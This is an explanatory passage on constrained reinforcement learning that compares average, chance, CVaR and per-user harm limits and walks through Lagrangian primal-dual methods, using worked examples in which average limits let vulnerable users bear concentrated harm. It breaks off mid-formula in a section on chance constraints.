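# Average, tail-risk and per-user safety constraints in constrained reinforcement learning

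## Reinforcement learning with a harm limit, when the agent acts on people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some measure of harm within a limit. Most experiments in the field use simulated robots, where harm means a collision or an overstrained joint. When the agent acts on people, by adjusting their drug doses or answering their questions, it matters whose harm the limit covers. The usual limit applies to average harm, which can stay low while a small group suffers badly. The main alternatives limit the probability of serious harm, the average harm in the worst cases, or the harm to each user separately.

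At every step the agent observes a state, which is a description of the current situation, and chooses an action. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) includes the example of treatment planning, where the state consists of a patient's vital signs and laboratory values, and the actions are drug doses and ventilator settings. The agent chooses actions by a rule called the policy, written π, which may be random, with fixed probabilities for each state. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and the situation moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. One complete run of this process is an episode. When the agent serves people, an episode is one user's course of interaction with it.

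The return is the total reward of an episode. Many papers discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1, but this section uses a plain sum because discounting does not affect how different users are treated. The same policy can produce different returns in different episodes, because the policy may randomise and the world is uncertain, so an ordinary agent maximises the expected return. This set-up, without any limit on harm, is a Markov decision process.

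### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) attaches a second number to each step, the cost, which stands for harm. Write R for the return of an episode and C for its total cost. The problem is then:

maximise E[R] over policies π, subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E means expected value and d is the budget. A policy that meets the limit is feasible, and the agent looks for the best policy among the feasible ones. The usual reference is a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought the definition to neural-network policies for simulated robots. They allow several costs, each with its own limit. Their reason for keeping cost apart from reward is a practical one: designers often find it easier to state a goal and a limit than to invent a single reward function that produces the right behaviour.

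The limit on E[C] is an expected-cost constraint, or average limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the most popular formulations because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return. A weight on cost (the Lagrange multiplier) can then combine the two into one quantity that standard methods can maximise. *LOCU* (2026), a newer paper on training under several constraints at once, keeps this definition and averages both reward and cost over a random starting state.

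### Who is in the average

The expectation E[C] averages over the agent's random choices, randomness in the environment, and the starting state, which is drawn from a fixed distribution ρ. Averaging over starting states is harmless enough in robotics. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026) start each episode of a simulated drone from one of 600 states and limit how far the drone overshoots its target height on average. It doesn't matter much if the drone does worse from some starting positions than from others.

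When each episode begins with a new user from a population, ρ is the user mix. Let u stand for a user type, meaning the lasting characteristics that determine how a person responds, and let Eᵤ[C] be the expected cost to a user of type u. Then

E[C] = Σ ρ(u) · Eᵤ[C], summing over all types u.

The average limit applies to this weighted sum, and each type's weight is its share of the population.

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) models the user type as a "context", a hidden parameter that stays fixed for the whole episode and changes how the process behaves. (The paper abbreviates the model's name to CMDP, although the model has no constraint.) For instance, website visitors behave differently according to age, gender and location, and the sugar levels of diabetes patients follow different courses at different ages. The context could instead be written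 into the state, but because no user changes type during an episode, the enlarged process would split into disconnected pieces, one for each type. Hallak and his co-authors count this against the enlarged model, because it generalises poorly from one type of user to another. The enlarged model still helps to explain the average limit, which adds up costs across these pieces even though no user moves between them.

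Language models have the same structure, with the prompt as the starting state. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example with two prompts and a limit of zero on the mean cost. The response to the first prompt has a cost of −10 and the response to the second has a cost of 5. The mean is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though its second response is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". One person may well have sent both prompts, but the arithmetic is the same if two different people sent them.

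Under an average limit, then, the right way to treat one user depends on who the other users are. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 blog post, shows this in a minimal example with two states, left and right, where only the first step counts. The agent earns a reward and a second score, and the average of the second score must not fall below zero. An episode that starts on the right earns 1 on both. From the left, the agent can stay, which earns 0 on both, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 but a second score of −1. If at most half of all episodes start on the left, the agent may always move, because the right-hand starts earn enough of the second score to offset the loss. If 60% start on the left, the best policy stays in one third of those episodes, and if 90% do, it stays in eight ninths of them, even though the left state itself is the same in each case.

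An ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is best from every starting state, but a constrained one generally does not, so whoever runs the agent must solve the problem again when the starting distribution changes (Tercan and Ozay, 2025, *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*). *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows a related problem in processes that can split into separate parts. If the limits apply to expected frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the remainder of an optimal plan should itself be optimal from wherever the plan has led. Limits on the path that actually occurs avoid this problem. A natural reading is that, once an episode has begun with a particular person, an average limit still makes that person's treatment depend on people who might have appeared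 instead.

### An example with two kinds of user

In a hypothetical example, an agent chooses the intensive or mild mode of a programme for each user's single episode. Of its users, 95% are robust and 5% are vulnerable. The budget d is 2.

| Mode | Return | Cost to a robust user | Cost to a vulnerable user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Mild | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent gives everyone the intensive mode. The mean cost is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95, which is within the budget. This policy also earns the highest possible return, 10, so it solves the constrained problem, and the agent would have chosen it even without a limit. Each vulnerable user bears a cost of 20, ten times the budget, and the vulnerable 5% bear slightly more than half of the total harm.

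If a share w of users is vulnerable, the mean cost of intensive mode for everyone is 1 + 19w, which stays within the budget as long as w is below about 5.3%. With 6% vulnerable users, the mean would be 2.14 and the policy would fail. An operator could bring it back within the budget by signing up additional robust users. The rarer the vulnerability, the less the budget protects each vulnerable person. At a share of 5%, intensive mode for everyone would still pass if it cost each vulnerable user 21, and at 1%, it would pass at 101.

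*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves a general version of this for harms that cannot be negative. For any cap μ on the mean, any higher level τ that counts as unacceptable, and any share w of cases such that w × τ is less than μ, some distribution of harm respects the cap while a share w of cases exceeds τ. The proof assigns a harm just above τ to that share and no harm to the rest, which is nearly the example above. The paper is about supervised fine-tuning of language models, so its cases are prompts. It proves only that such a distribution is possible, and does not establish how often trained agents produce one.

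### Lasting differences and luck

In the example, a user's type and the mode fully determine the cost. Suppose instead that all users are alike, and that the cost of intensive mode to any user is 1 in 95% of episodes and 20 in the other 5%, at random, so nobody can predict who will incur the higher cost. The distribution of episode costs is the same as before, and the mean is again 1.95. But 1.95 is now also each user's expected cost, so every user is within the budget.

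The difference between the two populations is clearer when the same users return. After ten episodes of intensive mode, a robust user in the first population has a total cost of 10 and a vulnerable user has 200. In the second population, every user has an expected total of 19.5, though actual totals vary somewhat.

Statisticians separate the two sources of variation with a standard identity:

Var(C) = Var(Eᵤ[C]) + E[Varᵤ(C)].

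The first term on the right measures how much expected cost varies between user types. The second is the variance due to chance within a type, averaged over users. Both populations have a total variance of about 17.1, but all of it comes from differences between users in the first population and from chance in the second. Real populations will have some of each.

The two cases cannot be told apart from a record of episode costs without the users' identities, so any limit that depends only on the overall distribution of episode costs must treat them alike. This is often obscured in the literature on tail risk. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015), which develops training methods for limits on the worst outcomes, assumes for simplicity that every episode starts from one fixed state and describes the extension to random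 starting states as straightforward. The extension is mathematically straightforward, but it changes what the limit means. If every episode starts from the same state and there are no hidden types, all the variation in cost is due to chance, and a limit on bad outcomes describes the risk that each person faces. In a mixed population, bad outcomes are due partly to chance and partly to some people being more vulnerable than others.

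### Four kinds of limit

In the table, t is a threshold for serious harm, δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it, and α is the size of the worst-case tail (0.05 for the worst 5%). CVaR stands for conditional value at risk.

| Limit | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Mean cost over all users and episodes is within the budget | E[C] ≤ d |
| Chance | The probability that an episode's cost exceeds the threshold is at most δ | P(C > t) ≤ δ |
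| CVaR | The mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes is within the budget | CVaRα(C) ≤ d |
| Per-user | The expected cost to each user, or each observable type, is within the budget | Eᵤ[C] ≤ d for every u |
| Per-user, realised-cost form | The cost that actually occurs is within the budget in every episode | P(C ≤ d) = 1 |

Notation and terms vary between papers. Chow and colleagues write α for the confidence level, so their tail has size 1 − α. Wachi and colleagues call the last row an almost-sure constraint. Their chance constraint limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, without adding up costs. Researchers also set limits on single steps, such as a maximum dose.

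The per-user limit uses the same expectation as the average limit but applies it to each person separately. Pandit and colleagues compare the two limits for problems with one decision per episode, where "contexts" take the place of users. In their average version, the best policy may exceed the budget in some contexts if it stays below it in others. Their per-context version forbids this but requires a safe option in every context. The example meets that condition because mild mode harms no one. A per-user limit also assumes that the agent can tell users apart. When their types are hidden, the limit is harder to meet and to check.

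Some of these limits imply others. If no episode exceeds the budget, then no user's expected cost does, and if no user's expected cost does, then neither does the mean over users. The converses do not hold. For example, the everyone-alike population above meets the per-user limit even though one episode in twenty costs 20. A CVaR limit also implies the average limit at the same budget, because the mean of the worst cases is never below the mean of all cases. A chance limit implies none of the others unless δ is zero, because it does not bound the cost of the episodes allowed to exceed the budget.

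## The case for limiting average harm with Lagrangian methods

Most research on constrained reinforcement learning limits average harm, even though this gives an individual user a weaker guarantee than a per-user limit, mainly because it is easier to compute. Standard software can solve the problem exactly when it is small and fully known, and ordinary reinforcement learning can approach a solution when it is not. The ethical argument for an average limit is that the best policy under it produces the largest possible total benefit for a given total harm. When the limit is tightened, that policy cuts harm first where doing so loses the least benefit, which often protects the most vulnerable users.

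### Expected cost as a count of visits

Suppose an agent follows one policy for many episodes while someone counts how often it takes action a in state s. The average count per episode is the occupancy measure, x(s, a). If each such visit has cost c(s, a), the expected cost of an episode is

E[C] = Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a), summing over all states and actions.

The expected return is the same sum with rewards in place of costs. Both sums are linear in x, so doubling the visits to a harmful state-action pair doubles its contribution to the total. They are not linear in the policy, because an early choice changes which states come later and the probabilities of successive choices multiply.

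Some sets of counts are impossible. Counts cannot be negative, and the visits to each state must equal the episodes that start there plus the arrivals from elsewhere:

Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + Σ P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′),

where P is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′. (With discounting, factors of γ appear in the formula.) These conditions are linear as well, so the whole constrained problem is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably. The result goes back to Altman's 1999 book. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, restate it along with the way back from counts to a policy: in state s, choose action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total count for s. The agent needs no memory of earlier steps, although it may need to randomise.

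Take the earlier example, in which 95% of users are robust and 5% vulnerable, and lower the budget from 2 to 1.5 so that the limit has some effect. Assume that the agent can see each user's type. Let x_R and x_V be the shares of all episodes in which a robust or a vulnerable user gets intensive mode. Mild mode returns 6 and intensive mode adds 4, so the linear program is:

maximise 6 + 4x_R + 4x_V, subject to x_R + 20x_V ≤ 1.5, with x_R between 0 and 0.95 and x_V between 0 and 0.05.

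The solution is x_R = 0.95 and x_V = 0.0275. Every robust user gets intensive mode, and a vulnerable user gets it with probability 0.0275/0.05, or 55%. The expected return is 9.91. Without randomising, the agent would have to give all vulnerable users mild mode, and the expected return would fall to 9.8. This loss is small, but Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, cite Altman for the point that the loss can be as large as the gap between the best and worst policies.

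A limit on average cost can also limit the probability of failure. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that if a designer sets the cost to 1 on entering a failure state and to 0 otherwise, the expected cost is essentially the probability of failure. Limits on CVaR or on the variance of cost often do not fit the linear structure and need specialised algorithms.

The linear program has one variable for every state-action pair and requires the transition probabilities P. Lagrangian methods can be used even when there are many states and P is unknown, as is usually the case for an agent that talks to people or adjusts their treatment.

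### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian moves the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed multiplier λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising L is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step. The multiplier is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of harm. When λ is zero, the agent ignores harm, and when λ is high enough, it gives up reward to avoid even slight harm.

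A designer could set the penalty weight for harm by hand, but Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, because no simple formula relates the weight to the resulting harm. It is usually much easier to set a limit on average harm and let an algorithm find the weight.

To find it, define the dual function g(λ) as the largest value of L that any policy achieves for a given multiplier λ. No feasible policy can have a return above g(λ), because the term in brackets never lowers L for a policy within budget and may raise it. Each multiplier therefore gives an upper bound on the constrained optimum. The dual problem is to find the multiplier with the lowest bound.

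In the example, intensive mode is worth choosing when its extra return of 4 exceeds λ times its cost. That holds for robust users when λ is below 4 and for vulnerable users when λ is below 0.2. If λ is below 0.2, everyone gets intensive mode and g(λ) = 10 − 0.45λ. Between 0.2 and 4, only robust users get it and g(λ) = 9.8 + 0.55λ. The two lines meet at λ = 0.2, where g reaches its minimum of 9.91, the same value that the linear program gave.

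So the multiplier is 4/20 = 0.2, the benefit of intensive mode to a vulnerable user divided by the harm. One more unit of the harm budget would increase return by 0.2. A vulnerable user suffers 5 units of harm for each unit of extra return, and a robust user only 0.25. An agent that has to reduce harm should therefore start with the vulnerable users, and this one does so without any instruction to favour them.

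The best ethical argument for the average limit is that the Lagrange multiplier gives everyone's harm the same weight, so the agent never accepts a large harm to one person for a small benefit while refusing a smaller harm to someone else for the same benefit. This argument assumes that a unit of harm is equally bad whoever bears it, and however much that person already bears. At a budget of 1.5, each vulnerable user still has an expected cost of 11. Anyone who thinks the eleventh unit of harm to one person is worse than the first unit to another would have to reflect this in the cost function or use a different limit.

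### One loop of a primal-dual method

A primal-dual method searches for the policy and the price together. One round of the loop goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with r − λc as the reward.
3. Estimate the new policy's mean cost, Ĉ.
4. Update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + β(Ĉ − d)), where β is a step size.

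The Lagrange multiplier rises when the mean cost is over budget and falls when the mean cost is under budget, though never below zero. The table below shows this loop on the example, with a budget of 1.5 and a step size of 0.1. For simplicity, the agent finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round and measures the mean cost without error.

| Round | Price | Mode for vulnerable users | Mean cost | Next price |
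|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Intensive | 1.95 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.045 | Intensive | 1.95 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.09 | Intensive | 1.95 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.135 | Intensive | 1.95 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.18 | Intensive | 1.95 | 0.225 |
| 6 | 0.225 | Mild | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.17 | Intensive | 1.95 | 0.215 |
| 8 | 0.215 | Mild | 0.95 | 0.16 |

The multiplier climbs to about 0.2 and stays near it. Each intensive round raises it by 0.045 and each mild round lowers it by 0.055, so these changes balance in the long run only if 55% of rounds are intensive. This average over rounds matches the linear program's answer, but no single round's policy gives vulnerable users intensive mode 55% of the time. If training stopped after round 7, the final policy would be over budget and would give every vulnerable user a cost of 20. If it stopped after round 8, every vulnerable user would get mild mode.

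### Why the duality gap is zero

In the example, the lowest upper bound equals the best return within the budget. In general there could be a gap between the two, and a Lagrangian method would then be optimizing for the wrong value. The usual guarantee for convex problems does not apply directly, because expected return and cost are not linear in the policy. Paternain, Chamon and their co-authors proved that the gap is nevertheless zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget, which is known as the Slater condition. The example satisfies this condition because using mild mode for everyone has zero cost. The condition fails when the budget is zero and costs cannot be negative, since no policy can then have an expected cost below the budget.

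The proof relies on the best achievable return being a concave function of the budget, meaning that the curve of return against budget never falls below a straight line between two of its points. Suppose π₁ is the best policy for a budget of 1 and π₂ the best for a budget of 2. An agent could toss a fair coin at the start of each episode to choose which policy to follow. Its mean cost would be at most 1.5, and its mean return would be halfway between theirs, so the best return for a budget of 1.5 must be at least that high. The coin toss averages the two policies' occupancy measures, and a single memoryless policy can always reproduce that average, so the agent does not have to remember the toss.

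For any budget, there is a straight line that touches a curve of this shape at that budget and lies on or above it everywhere else. The slope of that line is the multiplier. In the example, the curve rises with slope 4 up to a budget of 0.95, then with slope 0.2 up to 1.95, and is flat from there on.

Paternain and colleagues extend the result to policies that a neural network can represent. If the network can come within ε of any policy's action probabilities in every state, the error in its occupancy measure is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A sufficiently flexible network therefore loses almost nothing in principle.

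The theorem depends on the model being known or at least fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small counterexample in which a transition probability is only known to lie within a range and the policy must hold up across it. The duality gap is positive unless the range is a single value. This matters for agents that act on people, because designers will seldom know exactly how, for example, a patient responds to treatment.

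### Why a trained policy can still miss the limit

A zero duality gap means that, with the right multiplier, the maximum of the Lagrangian equals the best value achievable within the budget. Training with that multiplier can still produce a policy that exceeds the budget. In the example, when the multiplier is exactly 0.2, the two modes contribute equally to the Lagrangian for vulnerable users. Giving intensive mode to all of them therefore maximises the Lagrangian, as does giving it to none, but giving it to all exceeds the budget.

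*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers who proved the theorem, illustrates this problem with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at every step. No fixed set of Lagrange multipliers reliably produces that policy. If the multipliers make one region worth more than the other, the agent has no reason to visit the less valuable one, and if they make the regions worth the same, it has no reason to divide its time evenly.

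They solve this by continuing to update the Lagrange multiplier after training. The agent learns a good policy for every value of the multiplier, and in use it switches between these policies as the multiplier changes. Under their assumptions, long-run average harm then meets the limit with probability one, and the return falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. However, if the agent serves a stream of users, each person's treatment depends on the multiplier when they arrive, and so on how much harm earlier users suffered. In the table above, a vulnerable user who arrives in round 7 gets intensive mode, and an identical user in round 8 gets mild mode. This difference would be hard to justify to either of them, even though average harm meets the limit.

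Imperfect training adds further error. In *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) bound the distance between the best dual value found after K rounds and the optimal one. Their bound has one term that shrinks as K grows, one proportional to the Lagrange multiplier's step size, and one equal to the average error in training the policy at each multiplier value. More rounds do not remove this training error. To control it, they assume that the Lagrangian is strongly convex in the policy's parameters, which roughly means it is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. This assumption generally fails for neural networks.

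The agent also has to estimate its mean harm from a limited number of episodes, which is difficult if a few users account for much of that harm. Suppose everyone in the example gets intensive mode, so the true mean is 1.95. About 12% of random batches of 100 episodes include two or fewer vulnerable users. In those batches, the measured mean is at most 1.38, so the policy appears to be within a limit of 1.5 and the Lagrange multiplier falls when it should rise.

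### CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and PID-Lagrangian

The standard algorithms differ mostly in how they deal with these errors. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and his co-authors introduced in 2017, does not learn a price over many rounds. At each update it looks for the best new policy close to the current one whose predicted cost is within the budget, and it backtracks if the step would break the limit. As Kushwaha and colleagues set out, the new policy's expected cost exceeds the budget by at most

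√(2η) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where η is the permitted size of the step and ε is the largest expected change in cost, in any state, from following the new policy instead of the old one for a single step. This is a real guarantee during training, which the basic Lagrangian method lacks, but it can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the permitted excess is 1,400 times ε. CPO also needs heavier computation at each step, and its predictions of cost are themselves approximate.

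PPO-Lagrangian runs the loop described above using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular learning algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. OpenAI included PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline in Safety Gym, its 2019 set of simulated robot tasks, and concluded from the results that the field needed stronger or better-tuned algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian is simple to implement but sensitive to its settings. Chen and colleagues held the multiplier fixed at 1 or at 5 in a simulated car task and compared two learning rates over five runs each. The higher rate worked better at a multiplier of 1, where the lower one left the policy over the cost limit, but the lower rate worked better at a multiplier of 5. The multiplier changes throughout training, so no constant rate is likely to suit all of it. Their method adjusts the learning rate to the multiplier, and in four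 simulated tasks it matched or outperformed constant rates and trained more steadily.

PID-Lagrangian, which Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel proposed in 2020, changes how the Lagrange multiplier moves. In the basic loop, the multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it responds late and overshoots. PID control, a standard engineering technique, adds a term for the current violation and another for how fast cost is changing. The multiplier can then jump as soon as cost exceeds the limit, and begin to rise while cost is still climbing towards it. This damps the oscillation. Like the other two algorithms, PID-Lagrangian limits mean cost, so how heavy a tail of high-cost episodes each one leaves has to be measured.

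### Convergence and zero violation

Theorists have proved increasingly strong results for simpler settings. Under many early guarantees, a policy trained on enough data would come within ε of the best return but could exceed the limit by up to about ε. Bai and colleagues removed this violation by training against a slightly stricter limit, so that the learning error stays within the margin. The number of samples their method needs grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier method with zero violation. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes about 100 times the data instead of 100,000 times. They assume finite sets of states and actions, and a simulator that can produce the next state for any state and action the algorithm asks about. Nobody has such a simulator for people, and the zero-violation guarantee covers only the average limit.

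Ding and Lavaei study environments whose rewards, costs and dynamics drift over time. If every episode has a policy that stays below the limit by some margin, they can bound the multiplier by the number of steps divided by that margin (for rewards of at most 1 per step). A larger margin therefore gives a smaller bound. They add up violations over the whole run, so an episode under the limit can make up for one over it. They justify this with supply chains and energy systems, where supply and demand only have to balance in the long run. This is reasonable for electricity but less so for automated medical care, which they also mention as a changing environment, because one patient's mild course of treatment does not compensate another for a harmful one.

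Designers sometimes don't know the right limit in advance, for instance the safe dose of a new drug. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, estimate the limits during learning. Over T episodes, the total shortfall in reward and the total violation both grow roughly as √T, so the average violation per episode shrinks as 1/√T. Cautious estimates of the limit reduce both violations and reward. Their total violation lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones, whereas a one-sided count would add up only the violations.

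These results are more reassuring about the finished policy than about how the agent treats people while it learns. In their 2026 survey, Kushwaha and colleagues still describe safety during training as much harder to guarantee than safety at the end, usually requiring extra assumptions such as a safe initial policy.

### An average limit in behavioural health

Most of the experiments above involve robots or abstract problems, but Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose the same method for an agent that chooses supportive messages and other interventions for people with depression, addiction or serious mental illness. The state combines the user's lasting attributes (such as diagnosis), their history of engagement, and an estimate of their current emotional state from text, voice or self-report. The reward combines engagement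 with how well each action suits the user's emotional state. The cost represents ethical or emotional violations, and its expected total must stay below a threshold d. As in the usual training loop, the Lagrange multiplier rises whenever the estimated mean cost exceeds d.

They choose a constrained formulation because it sets an explicit boundary that clinicians and auditors can inspect, which a hand-tuned penalty does not. This is a good reason to prefer a limit to a penalty, but it doesn't justify putting the limit on the average. They also overstate what the constraint does when they say it enforces hard safety limits, since it holds only on average. They criticise existing systems for treating users as if they were alike, but their own limit pools distress across all users.

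The proposal includes a plan for simulations but no results. The simulations would compare the agent with a rule-based system and with agents that lack the constraint, and would again measure safety mainly by expected total cost. Even a successful simulation would not show whether a small group bore most of the harm, unless the researchers also reported costs by type of user. However, the state includes each user's diagnosis, so the agent could in principle learn to treat vulnerable people more gently once the penalty for harm is high enough.

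### Tightening the average

Defenders of the average limit can build on that possibility. If vulnerable users suffer too much under the current budget, they can reply, the budget is too generous and the operator should lower it. Keerthana and Gupta likewise treat the threshold as a dial between engagement and safety. In the example, the reply works very well:

| Budget | Multiplier | Vulnerable users given intensive mode | Expected cost to a vulnerable user | Expected return over all users |
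|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 20 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 55% | 11 | 9.91 |
| 1.05 | 0.2 | 10% | 2 | 9.82 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 0 | 8 |

Lowering the budget from 2 to 1.05 brings the expected cost to a vulnerable user down to 2 and reduces the return by less than 2%. Robust users lose nothing, and a per-user limit of 2 would produce exactly the same policy. Below 0.95, vulnerable users are already fully protected, so tightening the budget further only takes intensive mode away from robust users.

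However, the operator has to know to choose 1.05. That number depends on how many users are vulnerable and how badly intensive mode harms them, and an operator with this information could simply set a limit for each type. A cruder rule needs less information. If costs cannot be negative, a group that makes up a share w of users can have an expected cost of at most d/w per member, because the group's harm cannot exceed the total. To guarantee an expected cost of at most 2 per member to every group of at least 5% of users, the operator can set the budget to 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. In the example, this lowers the expected return to 6.4, close to the return from giving everyone mild mode. The rule is safe, but it lowers the return this far because it is based on the worst possible distribution of harm.

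The favourable result also depends on the agent recognising vulnerable users. If it could not, it would have to treat everyone alike, and a budget of 1.05 would still leave each vulnerable user with an expected cost of about 10.8. Even when the agent recognises them, tightening the budget can protect the wrong users if the vulnerable ones also gain the most from intensive mode.

Tightening an average limit can also make it limit the probability of a bad episode. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) want an agent to stay in a safe region for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. That probability is difficult to optimise directly, so they limit the probability of being unsafe averaged over the steps, which can be written as an expected cost. If an episode has N steps and this average is at most δ/N,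 the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so the chance of even one is at most δ. For 100 steps and δ = 5%, the average limit is 0.05%. This requires that a policy that safe exists, and the limit may be much stricter than necessary, because an agent that leaves the safe region once and stays outside for 50 steps adds 50 unsafe steps to the total. The limit also pools all episodes, so it does not distinguish bad luck from lasting vulnerability.

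## The case for limiting the probability of serious harm

A chance constraint sets a threshold t for serious harm and requires that an episode's cost exceed t with probability at most δ. Its advocates argue that people already state safety requirements in this form. A clinic might promise that at most 1% of its patients will exceed a lifetime dose limit, and an auditor could later check the promise by counting the patients who did. An average limit can't express this requirement, because two policies with the same mean cost may exceed a threshold at very different rates.

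Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, make this argument for equipment maintenance, clinical treatment and digital-health notifications. In one set of strategies they examined, every strategy had a mean cost within the budget, but several had more than a fifth of their cost distribution above it. Their cost is the quantity of treatment used, not harm, but the arithmetic is the same. They also reject the common compromise of adding a few standard deviations to the mean as a safety margin, because nobody can translate that margin into a tolerated failure rate.

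Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an average limit can allow a violation in every episode, as long as the total amount stays low enough. They argue that even one collision is unacceptable for a self-driving car.

The idea is older than reinforcement learning, since Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance constraints to mathematical programming in 1959. William Haskell and Rahul Jain later applied them to the total cost of a Markov decision process, and Masahiro Ono and colleagues used them in 2015 to plan robotic space exploration. The training methods of Chow and colleagues, mentioned earlier, also handle chance constraints.

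### Why visit counts are not enough

Whether a policy meets an average limit depends only on how often it takes each action in each state. Whether it meets a chance constraint also depends on which of those actions fall in the same episode. Suppose an episode has two steps, and at each one the agent takes either a harmful action with a cost of 1 or a harmless action with no cost. One policy tosses a coin at the start and takes the same action twice. Another tosses a new coin at each step. Both take the harmful action half the time at each step, so both have a mean cost of 1 per episode. But the first policy reaches a cost of 2 in half of all episodes, and the second in only a quarter.

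Kim and Jang use essentially this pair of policies to prove that the costs of the separate steps don't determine the probability of exceeding a budget. The gap between the policies grows with episode length. Over ten steps, the first policy still incurs the maximum cost in half of episodes, while the second does so in about one in a thousand.

A limit on the probability of serious harm lacks the linear structure that made the average limit easy to handle. The earlier proof of a zero duality gap relied on replacing a mixture of two policies with a single memoryless policy that had the same visit counts. Here, that replacement can change the probability of serious harm.

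### The remaining budget as part of the state

The standard remedy is to have the agent track how much harm it can still cause before crossing the threshold. This remaining budget, b, starts at t and falls by the cost of each step. The designer treats b below zero as a failure state and, as described earlier, assigns a new cost of 1 to entering it. The expected new cost is then the probability that the original cost exceeds t. This turns the chance constraint into a limit on average cost in a larger problem, so the linear program applies again.

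Suppose a patient has two sessions and the threshold on total cost is 5. An intensive session has a cost of 1 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2. A mild session has no cost but earns 4 less reward. If both sessions are intensive, the total exceeds 5 only when each has a cost of 4, which happens with probability 4%. Suppose this probability must be reduced to 1%. If the agent can't see the remaining budget, its best policy is to make one session always intensive and the other intensive a quarter of the time, which lowers the expected return by 3. If it can see the remaining budget, it can always make the first session intensive and restrict the second only when the first had a cost of 4. Making the second session intensive a quarter of the time in those cases meets the 1% limit and lowers the expected return by only 0.6.

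This kind of memory is also easier to defend to patients than a multiplier that changes as the agent serves other people, because each patient's treatment depends on the harm that he or she has already suffered. (Sauté RL uses the same device for a stricter limit.)

The drawback of including the budget in the state is that the number of states grows quickly. A problem with 100 states and 1,000 budget levels has 100,000 enlarged states, and tracking a second kind of harm at the same resolution raises this to 100 million. Solving the linear program also requires knowing the transition probabilities, so most learning methods use a different approach.

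### Limits on each step and on the whole episode

Many of these methods use Paternain and colleagues' simpler requirement that the agent stay inside a safe set of states for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Limiting the average per-step probability of being unsafe guarantees this, so ordinary primal-dual training still works.

When the task has no fixed end and later steps are discounted, the guarantee covers only a chosen number of steps and depends on a much stronger assumption, that some policy is already far safer than required. With a discount factor of 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps and δ = 5%, that policy must have at most a 0.018% chance of ever leaving the safe set.

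Chen, Subramanian and Paternain work with the whole-episode probability directly. They first show that the best return under the whole-episode limit is at least as high as under the per-step limit, and higher by at most λδT/(T + 1), where λ is the optimal multiplier of the per-step problem and T + 1 is the number of steps. For long episodes this bound is close to λδ. It shrinks as δ falls unless λ rises enough to offset the smaller δ, which can happen when safety is hard to achieve.

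They then derive a formula for how the probability of a safe episode changes with the policy's parameters θ:

∇P(safe) = E[G · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)], summing over steps,

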